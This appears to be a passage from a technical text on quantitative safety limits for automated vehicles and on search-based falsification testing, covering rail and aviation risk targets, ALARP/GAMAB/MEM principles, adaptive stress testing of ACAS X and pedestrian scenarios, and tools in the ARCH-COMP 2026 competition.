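To meet the stricter limit of 10⁻⁹, the car would have to stop within about 4.7 m. It cannot do that at 10 m/s, because it covers 5 m before it begins to brake. At 5 m/s (18 km/h) it stops in 4.6 m, and the rate falls to about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if step-outs stay as frequent and as often fatal. A city that insisted on the stricter limit would in effect be choosing that speed. It would also be relying on the bell curve to hold more than four standard deviations from the mean, where nobody has data.

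Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ would not apply to this collision, because a single death outside the flight crew would normally make a condition hazardous, not catastrophic. Nothing in the braking car has failed, either; it brakes as its designers intended, but too late.

### Reasons for a stricter or looser limit

The number of people a single failure can kill is a good reason for limits to differ. If a failure that kills 150 people happens 150 times less often than one that kills one person, the two cause the same number of deaths on average. Many people would want the larger accident to be even rarer than that. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, note that the usual definition of risk, frequency times severity, ignores this aversion to large accidents. A regulator may reasonably share the aversion, but it is a value judgement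 and should be stated as a separate factor so that people can debate it.

Hours of exposure, by contrast, are a reason for stricter limits on cars if the aim is to limit the total number of deaths. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 3 million hours, while a million cars driven for 300 hours each accumulate 300 million. At the same accident rate per hour, the cars would have a hundred times as many accidents. Exposure also affects how an individual's risks from flying and driving compare. Junietz and colleagues estimate that someone who takes two flights a year runs about a tenth of the annual risk of driving on German motorways, while someone who takes twenty runs a risk similar to that of driving.

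A car can usually stop when something breaks, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. Assessors should account for this advantage when they calculate the car's rate of dangerous failures. Suppose a car's main computer fails once in 10,000 hours and a backup brings the car to a harmless stop 999 times in 1,000. Dangerous failures then occur once in 10 million hours. Also loosening the limit because cars can stop would count the safe stops twice.

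Stopping is also less safe than it sounds. EU rules require a vehicle that can no longer drive itself to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which usually means stopping. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, stress that the car ends up only in the least risky position available at that moment. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop this way, from flash ice to a lost radio connection, and expect remote operators to make mistakes when deciding whether it can rejoin the traffic. The ability to stop also helps only if the car detects the problem in time. The braking car detects the pedestrian too late, and a backup computer would not change that.

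People accept much more risk when they have chosen it. Junietz and colleagues summarise older research that found almost no limit for voluntary activities such as climbing, but limits of about 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year for risks at work, 10⁻⁶ for involuntary risks, and 10⁻⁷ for major technologies such as nuclear power and chemical plants. This scheme counts the risk to train and airline passengers as involuntary because they have no control over the vehicle, even though they bought a ticket. The same applies to robotaxi passengers. Pedestrians have even less say and get no benefit from the ride, which supports a separate, stricter limit for them rather than a looser one for all road vehicles. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* accordingly treats society, users and other road users as separate parties.

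The best justification for a figure like the EU's is a comparison with what the system replaces. If a regulator refuses a robotaxi, people will mostly travel in cars with human drivers, and those cars kill people too. British regulators reasoned similarly when they based the Concorde limit on the accident record of existing aeroplanes. The thresholds in aviation and driving therefore differ largely because each domain started from the number of deaths its public was already living with, though this does not make either threshold right.

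A fault shared by a whole fleet is harder to express as a rate. EU rail law, as amended by the European Commission (2015), defines a systematic failure as one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. Suppose 10,000 robotaxis drive 30 million hours a year and cause three deaths a year, spread evenly. Another fleet of the same size causes none for ten years, then 30 in one morning, when an unusual kind of sleet blinds every car at once. Both fleets average 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. But the second fleet's records would show no deaths after nine years, and the bad morning could overwhelm the city's hospitals. A regulator concerned about such events also needs a limit on how many vehicles one condition can disable.

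### Two limits on the railways

Rail is a useful test of these reasons because a train can stop, like a car, but carries hundreds of people, like an aeroplane. The European Union Agency for Railways explains its rule in *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017). The rule applies to technical functions, such as a train's door control, whose failure can lead directly to a fatal accident.

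| Accident the failure could credibly cause | Highest failure rate per operating hour |
|---|---|
| Typically affects many people and kills several | 10⁻⁹ |
| Typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 10⁻⁷ |

"Very few" normally means no more than five people, and probably no more than three. The analyst counts the people exposed to the accident, because nobody knows in advance how many will die. For example, a derailment could kill many people, while a door that opens by mistake could kill one. The analyst must pick the most severe credible outcome.

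So on the railways the limit depends on the number of people at risk. The guide accounts for the ability to stop separately, through barriers, which are measures outside the system that prevent the accident or make it less severe. Suppose a signalling function could cause a collision between trains, and a separate system stops the trains in 99 of 100 such cases. The function is then allowed to fail once in 10 million hours, as long as the two systems don't fail for the same reason.

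These limits do not add up to a total for the railway, which Jovicic describes as too complex and varied for an overall criterion covering every contributor to safety. They cover only random hardware failures. Nobody can quantify mistakes in software and design, so for these the associated standards require a level of care in development that matches the limit, much as aviation does. Instead of using these limits, railway companies may follow a recognised code of practice or compare the system with a similar one already in use.

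If the rail rule applied to roads, a driverless car that endangers one pedestrian would fall in the 10⁻⁷ class and a driverless coach with 50 passengers in the 10⁻⁹ class, whereas the EU's road figure is the same for both.

### Three rules for choosing a limit

The European rail standard EN 50126 also sets out general principles for accepting risk. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) find the same principles in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 also lists positive risk balance and lets the manufacturer choose among the principles.

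*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) uses two limits. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below the lower one, nobody has to do anything more. In between, the operator has to adopt every safety measure whose cost is not out of proportion to the harm it prevents:

$$\text{adopt the measure if } C \le k \cdot V \cdot \Delta D$$

Here *C* is the cost, Δ*D* the expected number of deaths prevented, *V* the value placed on preventing one death, and *k* a factor, normally above 1, that weights the comparison in favour of safety. EN 50126 gives no values for the two limits. Junietz and colleagues quote a proposal that sets the upper limit at about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and the lower limit at 10⁻⁷, roughly the risk of being struck by lightning.

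The add-on that halves the braking car's reaction time prevents about 3 collisions in 10,000 step-outs, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, or 0.0009 deaths over 15,000 hours of driving. With *V* at $10 million and *k* at 3, both chosen for illustration, the operator has to fit it if it costs less than $27,000, even though step-outs alone do not take the car over the EU's total. Unlike a fixed threshold, ALARP gives a manufacturer a reason to improve a car that already meets the threshold.

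*At least as good as the existing system*, known by its French initials as GAMAB, is a direct comparison:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{existing}}$$

GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe as an existing one. The rule is easy to defend because it doesn't require deciding how much risk is acceptable in general, but someone has to choose the existing system used for comparison. Op den Camp and de Gelder distinguish GAMAB from positive risk balance, which compares an automated vehicle specifically with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. Under GAMAB, a new robotaxi might one day have to match the robotaxis already in service, so the limit would tighten as they improved, even if the rule stayed the same.

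*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the age at which people are least likely to die, which is about ten. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that death rate to anybody's risk, because people are exposed to several such systems at once. With recent German figures, Junietz and colleagues put the limit at

$$R_{\text{individual}} \le \frac{\text{MEM}}{20} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-6} \text{ deaths per person per year}$$

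Suppose 10,000 braking cars each drive 3,000 hours a year in a city of a million people. At 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, they kill 2.6 people a year, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ per resident, which is just over the limit. With 5,000 of the same cars, the risk would be well under the limit. Under MEM, a fleet can therefore be barred from growing even if every added car is safer than the human driver it replaces. That is a strange result for a system that replaces an existing risk, and MEM seems better suited to one that adds a new risk, such as delivery drones over people's homes.

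### What people say they will accept

None of these rules is based on public opinion. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) measured it indirectly by surveying 499 people, a convenience sample of Tianjin residents according to Insurance Journal (2018). Roughly half rated traffic risks from human-driven vehicles and the rest rated the same risks from self-driving ones, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The requirement that self-driving vehicles be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones comes from comparing the death rates at which equal shares of the two groups accepted the risk. Half of the respondents would accept self-driving vehicles only at a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

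In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers.

| Harm | Times as safe, South Korea | Times as safe, China |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The agreement between the two countries is somewhat reassuring, but the absolute answers call for caution. Half of the Korean respondents accepted a death rate of 10⁻⁵ per person per year from human drivers. The actual rate was 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, and Koreans still drove. If people live with eight times the risk they call acceptable, they probably also overstate the safety they would insist on from self-driving cars. The ratio between the accepted rates for the two kinds of vehicle is more believable than either rate, because both groups answered the same questions.

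In another experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that a taxi had the safety record of an average driver. Students who read that the taxi drove itself were less willing to accept the risk, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. A regulator could respond by setting a stricter limit, but better evidence or inspection by someone the public trusts might increase acceptance as much. Ciuffo and colleagues allow manufacturers to consider the low tolerance of automated crashes when setting their criteria, but don't say how much it should change them.

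### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves argue that a stricter limit also leads to more deaths if it keeps cars off the road that are safer than human drivers. In an invented example, human drivers in a region cause 1,000 deaths a year, and automated cars would take over half of the driving as soon as the regulator allowed it. If the automated cars start out 10% safer than people and improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years, they are 50% safer on average and save an average of 250 lives a year, or 2,500 over the decade. If the regulator waits until the cars are 90% safer, they save nobody during those ten years, even if they improve just as fast in testing.

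Overestimating the cars' initial safety can reverse this result. If they are 30% more dangerous than human drivers at first, and only 10% safer after ten years, early release leads to 500 additional deaths. Junietz and colleagues report, from Airbus data, that each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aeroplanes already flying, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They take this as an argument for early release with close monitoring, and society did benefit in the end. But the higher initial rates also suggest that it is optimistic to expect a new technology to be "slightly safer from the first day".

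Another objection, from Liu, Wang and Vincent, is that cars that are only a little safer will still cause many crashes, and an overreaction to these could put people off automated cars for years. In the example, the mature cars save 450 lives a year, so a backlash that kept them off the road for six years would lead to 2,700 more deaths, which is more than early release had prevented. Nobody knows how likely such a backlash is.

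A small first fleet seems the best answer to both objections. It gives up some of the early benefit, but limits the harm if the estimate is wrong. The new airliners did not visibly raise the overall accident rate because there were so few of them at first.

### Dividing a total

Once a regulator or manufacturer has settled on a total, engineers need to know how much of it each part of the system and each type of scenario may use. With *θ* for the total and *θᵢ* for the share of scenario type or cause *i*, the rule is

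$$\sum_i \theta_i \le \theta$$

The simplest approach is to split the allowed failures equally. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a model that gives half to the vehicle's own systems and half to the "virtual driver", the software that does the driving. This is easy to administer but does not account for which half is harder to make safe.

exida, a company that specialises in functional safety, starts from accident data instead, in Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality* (2024). Its total is the 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on German motorways, assuming an average speed of 100 km/h. It subtracts 10⁻⁸ for random hardware failures and provisionally gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ to one common scenario, another vehicle cutting in. That leaves 1.11 × 10⁻⁷ for everything else. When exida simulated cut-ins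 under the full range of traffic conditions, the system came nowhere near its share. It met the target only with the most dangerous conditions, such as large differences in speed, kept within limits. exida therefore suggests that the car should monitor the traffic and hand supervision back to the driver outside those limits.

The same approach can be used to set the braking car's speed. Suppose step-outs cause 20% of the deaths in human driving on its streets, and its maker allots them 20% of the EU figure, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. The car's rate of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ is more than four times that share, although it is still below the EU total. Slowing from 36 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance to about 10 m and lowers the rate to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the share. If that is too slow for the passengers, the maker can allot more to step-outs, but must then allot less to another scenario.

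Under ISO 21448, manufacturers derive a separate criterion for each hazardous behaviour. Betschinske and colleagues analyse an example in which the hazard is an automatic emergency brake that activates for no reason, and the limit is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 700 billion km a year and have 100,000 such collisions, the system may brake needlessly at most once in 7 million km. Even if the risk allowed for each hazard looks small, the combined risk may be too high, so someone also has to check the total.

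Ciuffo and colleagues warn that adding up the remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, since many of them arise only in rare conditions. The risk of a pedestrian stepping out in heavy rain may be counted twice, under both "step-outs" and "rain". Scenarios that nobody has thought of aren't counted at all, which is a good reason to leave part of the total unallocated.

Shares have to reflect how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and changes of brightness to camera images from 1,996 real drives and gave them to Alpamayo R1, an AI model that plans a car's path and explains its choice in words. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping its lane. But among the cases where the disturbance changed its explanation, 11.8% of those at stop signals were in the two groups with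 the largest changes of path, compared with 2.9% of those in lane keeping. These figures don't directly measure deaths, because a change of path is not a crash, but they do show that a manufacturer who allotted shares by tolerance to noise alone would give stop signals too little attention.

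## Searching for failing scenarios

An engineer who knows how often a system may fail still has to find the scenarios in which it does. Simple arithmetic is enough for the braking car, which hits anyone who steps out less than 13.3 m ahead. No such calculation is possible for a neural network driving through a busy junction, so testers write programs that run many simulations and use the results to look for a failure.

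### The search loop

Such a program repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a scenario by fixing the value of every disturbance.
2. It simulates the system in that scenario.
3. It scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement, usually by its robustness or by the smallest distance between the vehicle and whatever it should avoid.
4. It uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and stops when a run fails or the budget runs out.

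Suppose the program starts with a pedestrian at 40 m and moves them 10 m closer after each run as long as the score keeps falling. The scores are 26.7, 16.7, 6.7 and −3.3, so the fourth run, at 10 m, is a counterexample. A tester who drew distances from the bell curve would need about 2,300 runs on average to find one.

Searching over a single distance doesn't require guidance, since drawing distances evenly between 0 and 70 m would also produce a collision in about five runs. Guidance becomes necessary when disturbances unfold over time. If a pedestrian can speed up, slow down or hold their pace each second, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible ten-second walks. Two pedestrians have about 3.5 billion combinations, of which perhaps only a handful end in a collision.

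### Optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning

Optimisation methods treat a whole scenario as one long list of numbers and look for the list with the lowest score. Simulated annealing does this by a random walk. It makes a small random change to the current scenario **x** and accepts the new scenario **x**′ if the score *c* goes down. If the score goes up, it accepts the change with probability

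$$e^{-\beta\,(c(\mathbf{x}')-c(\mathbf{x}))}$$

Moving the pedestrian from 20 m to 22 m raises the score by 2. The program accepts this move 37% of the time when *β* is 0.5, and about once in 22,000 times when *β* is 5. Testers usually raise *β* during the search, so the program explores widely at first and rarely accepts a worse scenario later. A program that accepted only improvements could get stuck at a scenario that is closer to failure than all its neighbours but still safe.

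Evolutionary algorithms keep the lowest-scoring scenarios in a population, join the beginning of one pedestrian's walk to the end of another's, and add random changes. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts the scores of untried scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then simulates a scenario that looks dangerous or whose predicted score is very uncertain. This extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

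Path-planning methods build a scenario piece by piece. A common one, the rapidly exploring random tree, comes from robotics. The program picks a random target situation, for example a pedestrian 3 m in front of the car while the car is moving at 8 m/s. It finds the situation nearest to the target among those it has already simulated. From there, it looks for a disturbance that leads towards the target, simulates one step and adds the result to the tree as a new branch. Branches share their opening seconds, so the program doesn't have to simulate those again. "Nearest" is difficult to define, because a pedestrian one metre from the car's lane may be walking away from it and so be far from stepping in front of the car.

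In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the current situation. It learns by trial and error, with a high reward when the system fails. A trained policy can steer a pedestrian into the car's path from many starting positions.

The table summarises what the survey by Corso and colleagues reports about each method's needs and weaknesses.

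| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | A score for each complete run | Long scenarios, which have too many possible sequences |
| Evolutionary algorithms | A score for each complete run | They rely on rules of thumb and have no guarantee of converging |
| Bayesian optimisation | A score, which may be noisy | Many disturbances or many runs, which overload the statistical model |
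| Random trees | Access to the simulated situation, and exact replay or restart | Simulators with uncontrolled randomness, long scenarios, and systems that can reach only a few of the possible situations |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulator that can reset and step forward, and usually access to the situation | It may need very many runs, and training can be fragile |

Some programs combine methods. One in the survey uses Bayesian optimisation to pick promising regions and a second statistical model to search inside each.

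### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that the likelihood matters because in many settings some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment and cause a crash that no driving software could prevent. Engineers learn more from failures made up of ordinary events.

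In the method's notation, *xₜ* is the disturbance at time *t* and *sₜ* is the situation at that time. The aim is to find the disturbances that maximise

$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in failure}$$

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, not a product of probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end, if the run failed} \\ -d & \text{at the end, if it did not} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

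*R_E* is a constant, usually 0, and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing. The logarithm of an unlikely disturbance's probability is a large negative number, so the program loses reward whenever it makes the pedestrian do something unlikely.

The braking car example has only one disturbance, the pedestrian's distance. The table gives the log-likelihood relative to the peak of the bell curve and uses the robustness in metres as the miss distance.

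| Step-out | Outcome | Log-likelihood | Miss penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Safe stop | 0 | −26.7 | −26.7 |
| 24 m | Safe stop | −2.0 | −10.7 | −12.7 |
| 16 m | Safe stop | −4.5 | −2.7 | −7.2 |
| 13 m | Collision | −5.7 | 0 | −5.7 |
| 5 m | Collision | −9.6 | 0 | −9.6 |

In falsification, 5 m and 13 m would be equally acceptable, whereas this reward is higher at 13 m and steers the search towards collisions just under 13.3 m. This works only if the miss penalty is large enough. At 0.3 per metre instead of 1, a safe stop at about 21 m would have the highest total, −5.1, and the program would select it over every collision.

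Lee and colleagues do not distinguish between mild and severe failures, so the most likely failure may be trivial. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) modifies the reward to account for severity as well as likelihood.

### What it found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing for airliners. They received the software as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so they could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random numbers by choosing a seed for each simulated second. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The search could therefore return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

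It chose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

*Q* is the branch's average total reward so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the branch, and *N* is the number of times it has reached the point where the branch begins. The constant *c*, here 100, controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has reached that point 100 times, and one branch has an average of −20 from 50 tries while another has an average of −40 from two. The formula gives 10 for the first and 112 for the second, so the search tries the second branch again.

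The team ran 100 searches on encounters between two aircraft, each starting from a realistic position likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The search varied how the pilots flew when they had no advisory from the system. Pilots always obeyed advisories, responding after 5 seconds to the first and after 3 seconds to later ones. With up to 2,000 simulations per search, 18 of the 100 searches found a near mid-air collision. With three aircraft and up to 1,000 simulations per search, 25 of 100 found one. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain random simulation given the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions.

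The search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near collisions, so the 18% figure is not a failure rate. In ordinary simulations of almost six million encounters, a later prototype had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000, a rate roughly a thousand times lower.

Many of the failures involved the pilots' delay in responding. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height before the pilot responded, and the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. A more useful discovery came from the three-aircraft encounters. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and an instruction to follow the same climb rate. They approached each other horizontally without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

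Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They kept the ten best results from each of 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of these 27,000 results contained such a failure. When they searched for encounters in which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not, 39 did. This agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the list of cases where it does worse is more useful in practice. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

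### At a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to road vehicles. A simulated car approaches a crossing at 25 mph, and the search controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. The penalty for a run without a collision is 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian, which is large enough to rule out the preference for safe stops described above.

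The team compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. The table shows how many simulated time steps each method used.

| Scenario | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
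| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but their own figures show 43% for the second scenario. They also multiplied the average length of a tree search by 100 to account for the repeats needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the neural network used. The network's more consistent advantage is that it found more probable collisions in all three scenarios.

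The second scenario also exposed a fault that engineers could fix. The driving software ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road, so it had very little time to react when a person walked briskly from the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should also account for people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios the pedestrian turned into the car's path and was to blame, so the designers had nothing to improve.

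### Unfair, repeated and false failures

These searches often find scenarios in which a pedestrian walks into the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) addressed this by counting a collision only if the car had behaved improperly beforehand. They judged its behaviour by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Mobileye's researchers. The rules define a safe distance based on the speeds, reaction times and braking power of those involved, and require a proper response, such as braking hard enough, when the gap is smaller than that.

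Under the original reward, most collisions were not the car's fault. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly for part of every run that ended in a collision, and for more than a quarter of the time in most of those runs. In one, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all when a person walked out in front of it.

How well the remedy works depends on the rule for assigning blame. For the braking car, a search using the EU formula for avoidable collisions would return only step-outs between 10.8 and 13.3 m and would never identify the car's speed as a possible fault.

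Some unfair scenarios are also impossible. A program that can place a pedestrian anywhere at each step may produce one who jumps ten metres in a tenth of a second. Testers prevent this by letting the program control the pedestrian's acceleration, within human limits, instead of the position. They can also penalise the program when other road users break traffic laws. Rewarding it for choosing likely disturbances helps too, provided the probability model is realistic.

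Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe Foresee, a program that changes the vehicle model or steering of a nearby road user and checks that the new vehicle fits into the gap. They consider the resulting scenarios realistic by design, partly because the simulator allows them. This overstates their realism, since Foresee picks the steering value at random from everything the simulator accepts, including extremes that drivers seldom use in traffic.

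A search may also find the same failure over and over. Corso, Du and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing on two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and asked for 25 failures. All 25 showed a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. They then replaced the fixed reward for a failure with one proportional to its average distance from failures already found:

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(\tau,\tau_i)$$

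Here *τ* is the path in the new failure, *τᵢ* are the paths in up to *μ* earlier failures, and *γ* sets the size of the reward. *D* is the average distance between matching segments of two paths, each divided into the same number of segments.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
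| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the new reward and the same number of iterations, the search found two problems that the original search had missed. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, because different paths can have the same cause. The team left combining this reward with the one for improper driving to future work. Engineers can also group failures by cause afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did by hand for ACAS X.

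Other failures exist only in the simulator. Naziri and Stocco found that some map locations contain invisible objects, which vehicles hit if they start there. To avoid these collisions, they placed each vehicle slightly above the road and let simulated gravity lower it. Without this step, a search that rewards collisions could have returned these crashes repeatedly.

A similar problem arises when a program saves time by searching a simplified copy of the system, because the copy may fail where the original does not. ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours to run, repeats each failure on the original and uses those that do not recur to improve the copy. It is one of eight tools in the latest ARCH falsification competition, described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). The competition's independent checker could not confirm some counterexamples reported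 by FalCAuN, a tool that evaluates requirements only at separate moments and can overlook what happens between them. The checker can also be too strict. It rejected some tests because rounding had raised a throttle value to exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range. Replaying a failure in a second simulator or on a test track gives stronger confirmation.

A misleading score can keep a search from finding failures at all. One requirement in the competition says that if an engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4. To break it, a search has to keep the engine slow and still make the car go fast. Suppose that in one run the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 30. The run satisfies the requirement because the engine exceeded its limit, and its robustness is

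$$\max(3400-3000,\ 35-30) = 400$$

If the speed rises to 34, the run is closer to a violation, but the score stays at 400. Going faster therefore doesn't improve the score until the program has brought the engine speed almost down to its limit. ForeSee, a competition tool unrelated to Naziri and Stocco's Foresee, needs no rescaling because it doesn't compare the two numbers. It uses tree search to decide which part of the requirement to work on and then optimises that part alone.

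### The 2026 competition

The competition gives participants simulated machines, including an automatic transmission, a line of five cars and a pacemaker. Each tool makes ten attempts to find a violation of each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Participants run the tools on their own computers and submit the inputs they found.

One requirement is that the car with the automatic transmission stays below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Khandait and colleagues report these results for inputs in a fixed format:

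| Tool | How it searches | Successful attempts | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | No guidance | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with scores partly written by engineers | 0 of 10 | – |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | A language model, GPT-5, proposes inputs | 10 of 10 | 1 |

GLLMPro gives the language model the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier runs. Breaking this requirement takes heavy throttle and little braking, which a driver might also try first. The benchmark had been public for years and the prompts kept its original signal names, so the model may have seen the benchmark in training. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar system.

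Random testing did well on easier requirements. It found a violation of an engine speed limit in all ten attempts, after 19 simulations on average. By contrast, no tool reported a violation of the requirement that a steam condenser's pressure stay within a narrow band.

Khandait and colleagues reasonably declined to name a winner. The tools did not all attempt the same requirements, and some needed tuning for each one. ATheNA's developers wrote its scores after studying the models' internals, which a tester of a true black box could not do. CRLFal used a limit of 100 simulations, while another tool spread 1,500 over all the requirements for a machine. A developer choosing a tool would do better to try several on a system like their own than to rely on this comparison.

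### Near misses in city driving

Foresee starts from simulations that ended safely. It forecasts the paths of the tested car and nearby road users and ranks the moments when they nearly met. It then cuts out a few seconds around each of the riskiest moments and runs four altered versions of each segment. This avoids simulating a whole route just to change one moment near its end.

Naziri and Stocco tested it on InterFuser and TransFuser, two neural-network driving systems that use cameras and laser scanners, in the CARLA city simulator. They began with 120 routes and discarded those on which the system already failed, leaving 103 for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser. They compared Foresee with cuts at random moments and with SelfOracle, which looks for moments when the camera images are unlike those in its training data. They repeated everything three times. With 10-second cuts around up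 to four moments per route, the average numbers of collisions were:

| System | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| TransFuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 53 | 88 | 122 |

The overall gain of 129% over random moments comes mostly from InterFuser. For TransFuser the gain is about 37%, and Naziri and Stocco rate the difference as very small compared with the variation between runs. A developer should therefore not expect a 129% gain for a new driving system.

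They also altered every second of the InterFuser routes, which took about 43 days of computing and exposed 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many with far fewer simulations. They also applied Foresee to the routes where DriveFuzz, an established program that alters whole scenarios, had found no failures. This raised the number of failures found by up to 94%. Combining two methods that miss different failures can therefore reveal more than running either one for longer.

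Testers of such systems can also vary the camera images, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj did with Alpamayo R1. They used images from recorded drives, so a change in the planned path could not affect what the car met next. To find out whether a disturbed image leads to a crash, testers need a simulator that responds to the car's movements, such as CARLA.

### Falsification as a standard in its own right

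A search for failures takes little enough computing time that a small developer can repeat it after every software update. Simulations in the Foresee study took 22.5 seconds on average, so 1,500 of them would take about nine hours on one computer. By comparison, demonstrating a failure rate below one per million hours requires three million failure-free hours.

The result also does not depend on a scenario distribution, which is often the least certain part of an assessment. Adaptive stress testing does need a probability model, but an error in that model affects only which failures the search tends to find. The failures are still valid as long as the simulation is accurate.

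Engineers can replay a counterexample, trace its cause and run it again after a repair, whereas a figure such as 4.3 collisions in 10,000 step-outs does not show them what to change.

A standard based on falsification still needs a rule about which failures matter. It could require the developer to repair each avoidable failure or justify leaving it. This would be more reasonable than requiring every failure to be repaired, because some collisions are unavoidable and some repairs could make the system worse. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could prevent some near collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres if it intervened earlier, but pilots would then receive more alerts. If the developer justified leaving a failure because it was too rare, the argument would again depend on the scenario distribution.

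The standard would also have to specify who searches and how thorough the search must be, because a developer could otherwise pass by using a weak method. In the competition, ten attempts at random testing, each with up to 1,500 simulations, failed to push the car's speed to 120, while GLLMPro did so in one attempt. An assessor should therefore choose the methods and the number of simulations independently of the developer, and first try them on a system with known faults.

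## What it means when the search finds nothing

An assessor may run good search methods for a week and find no failure. The assessor cannot then conclude that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*, as they could after *n* failure-free trials in ordinary use. That rule does not apply to a search, however long it ran, because the search program chose the scenarios.

### Random runs and chosen runs

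Let *qᵢ* be the chance that run *i* fails, given the runs before it and the way the tester or program chose it. The chance that *n* runs all pass is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

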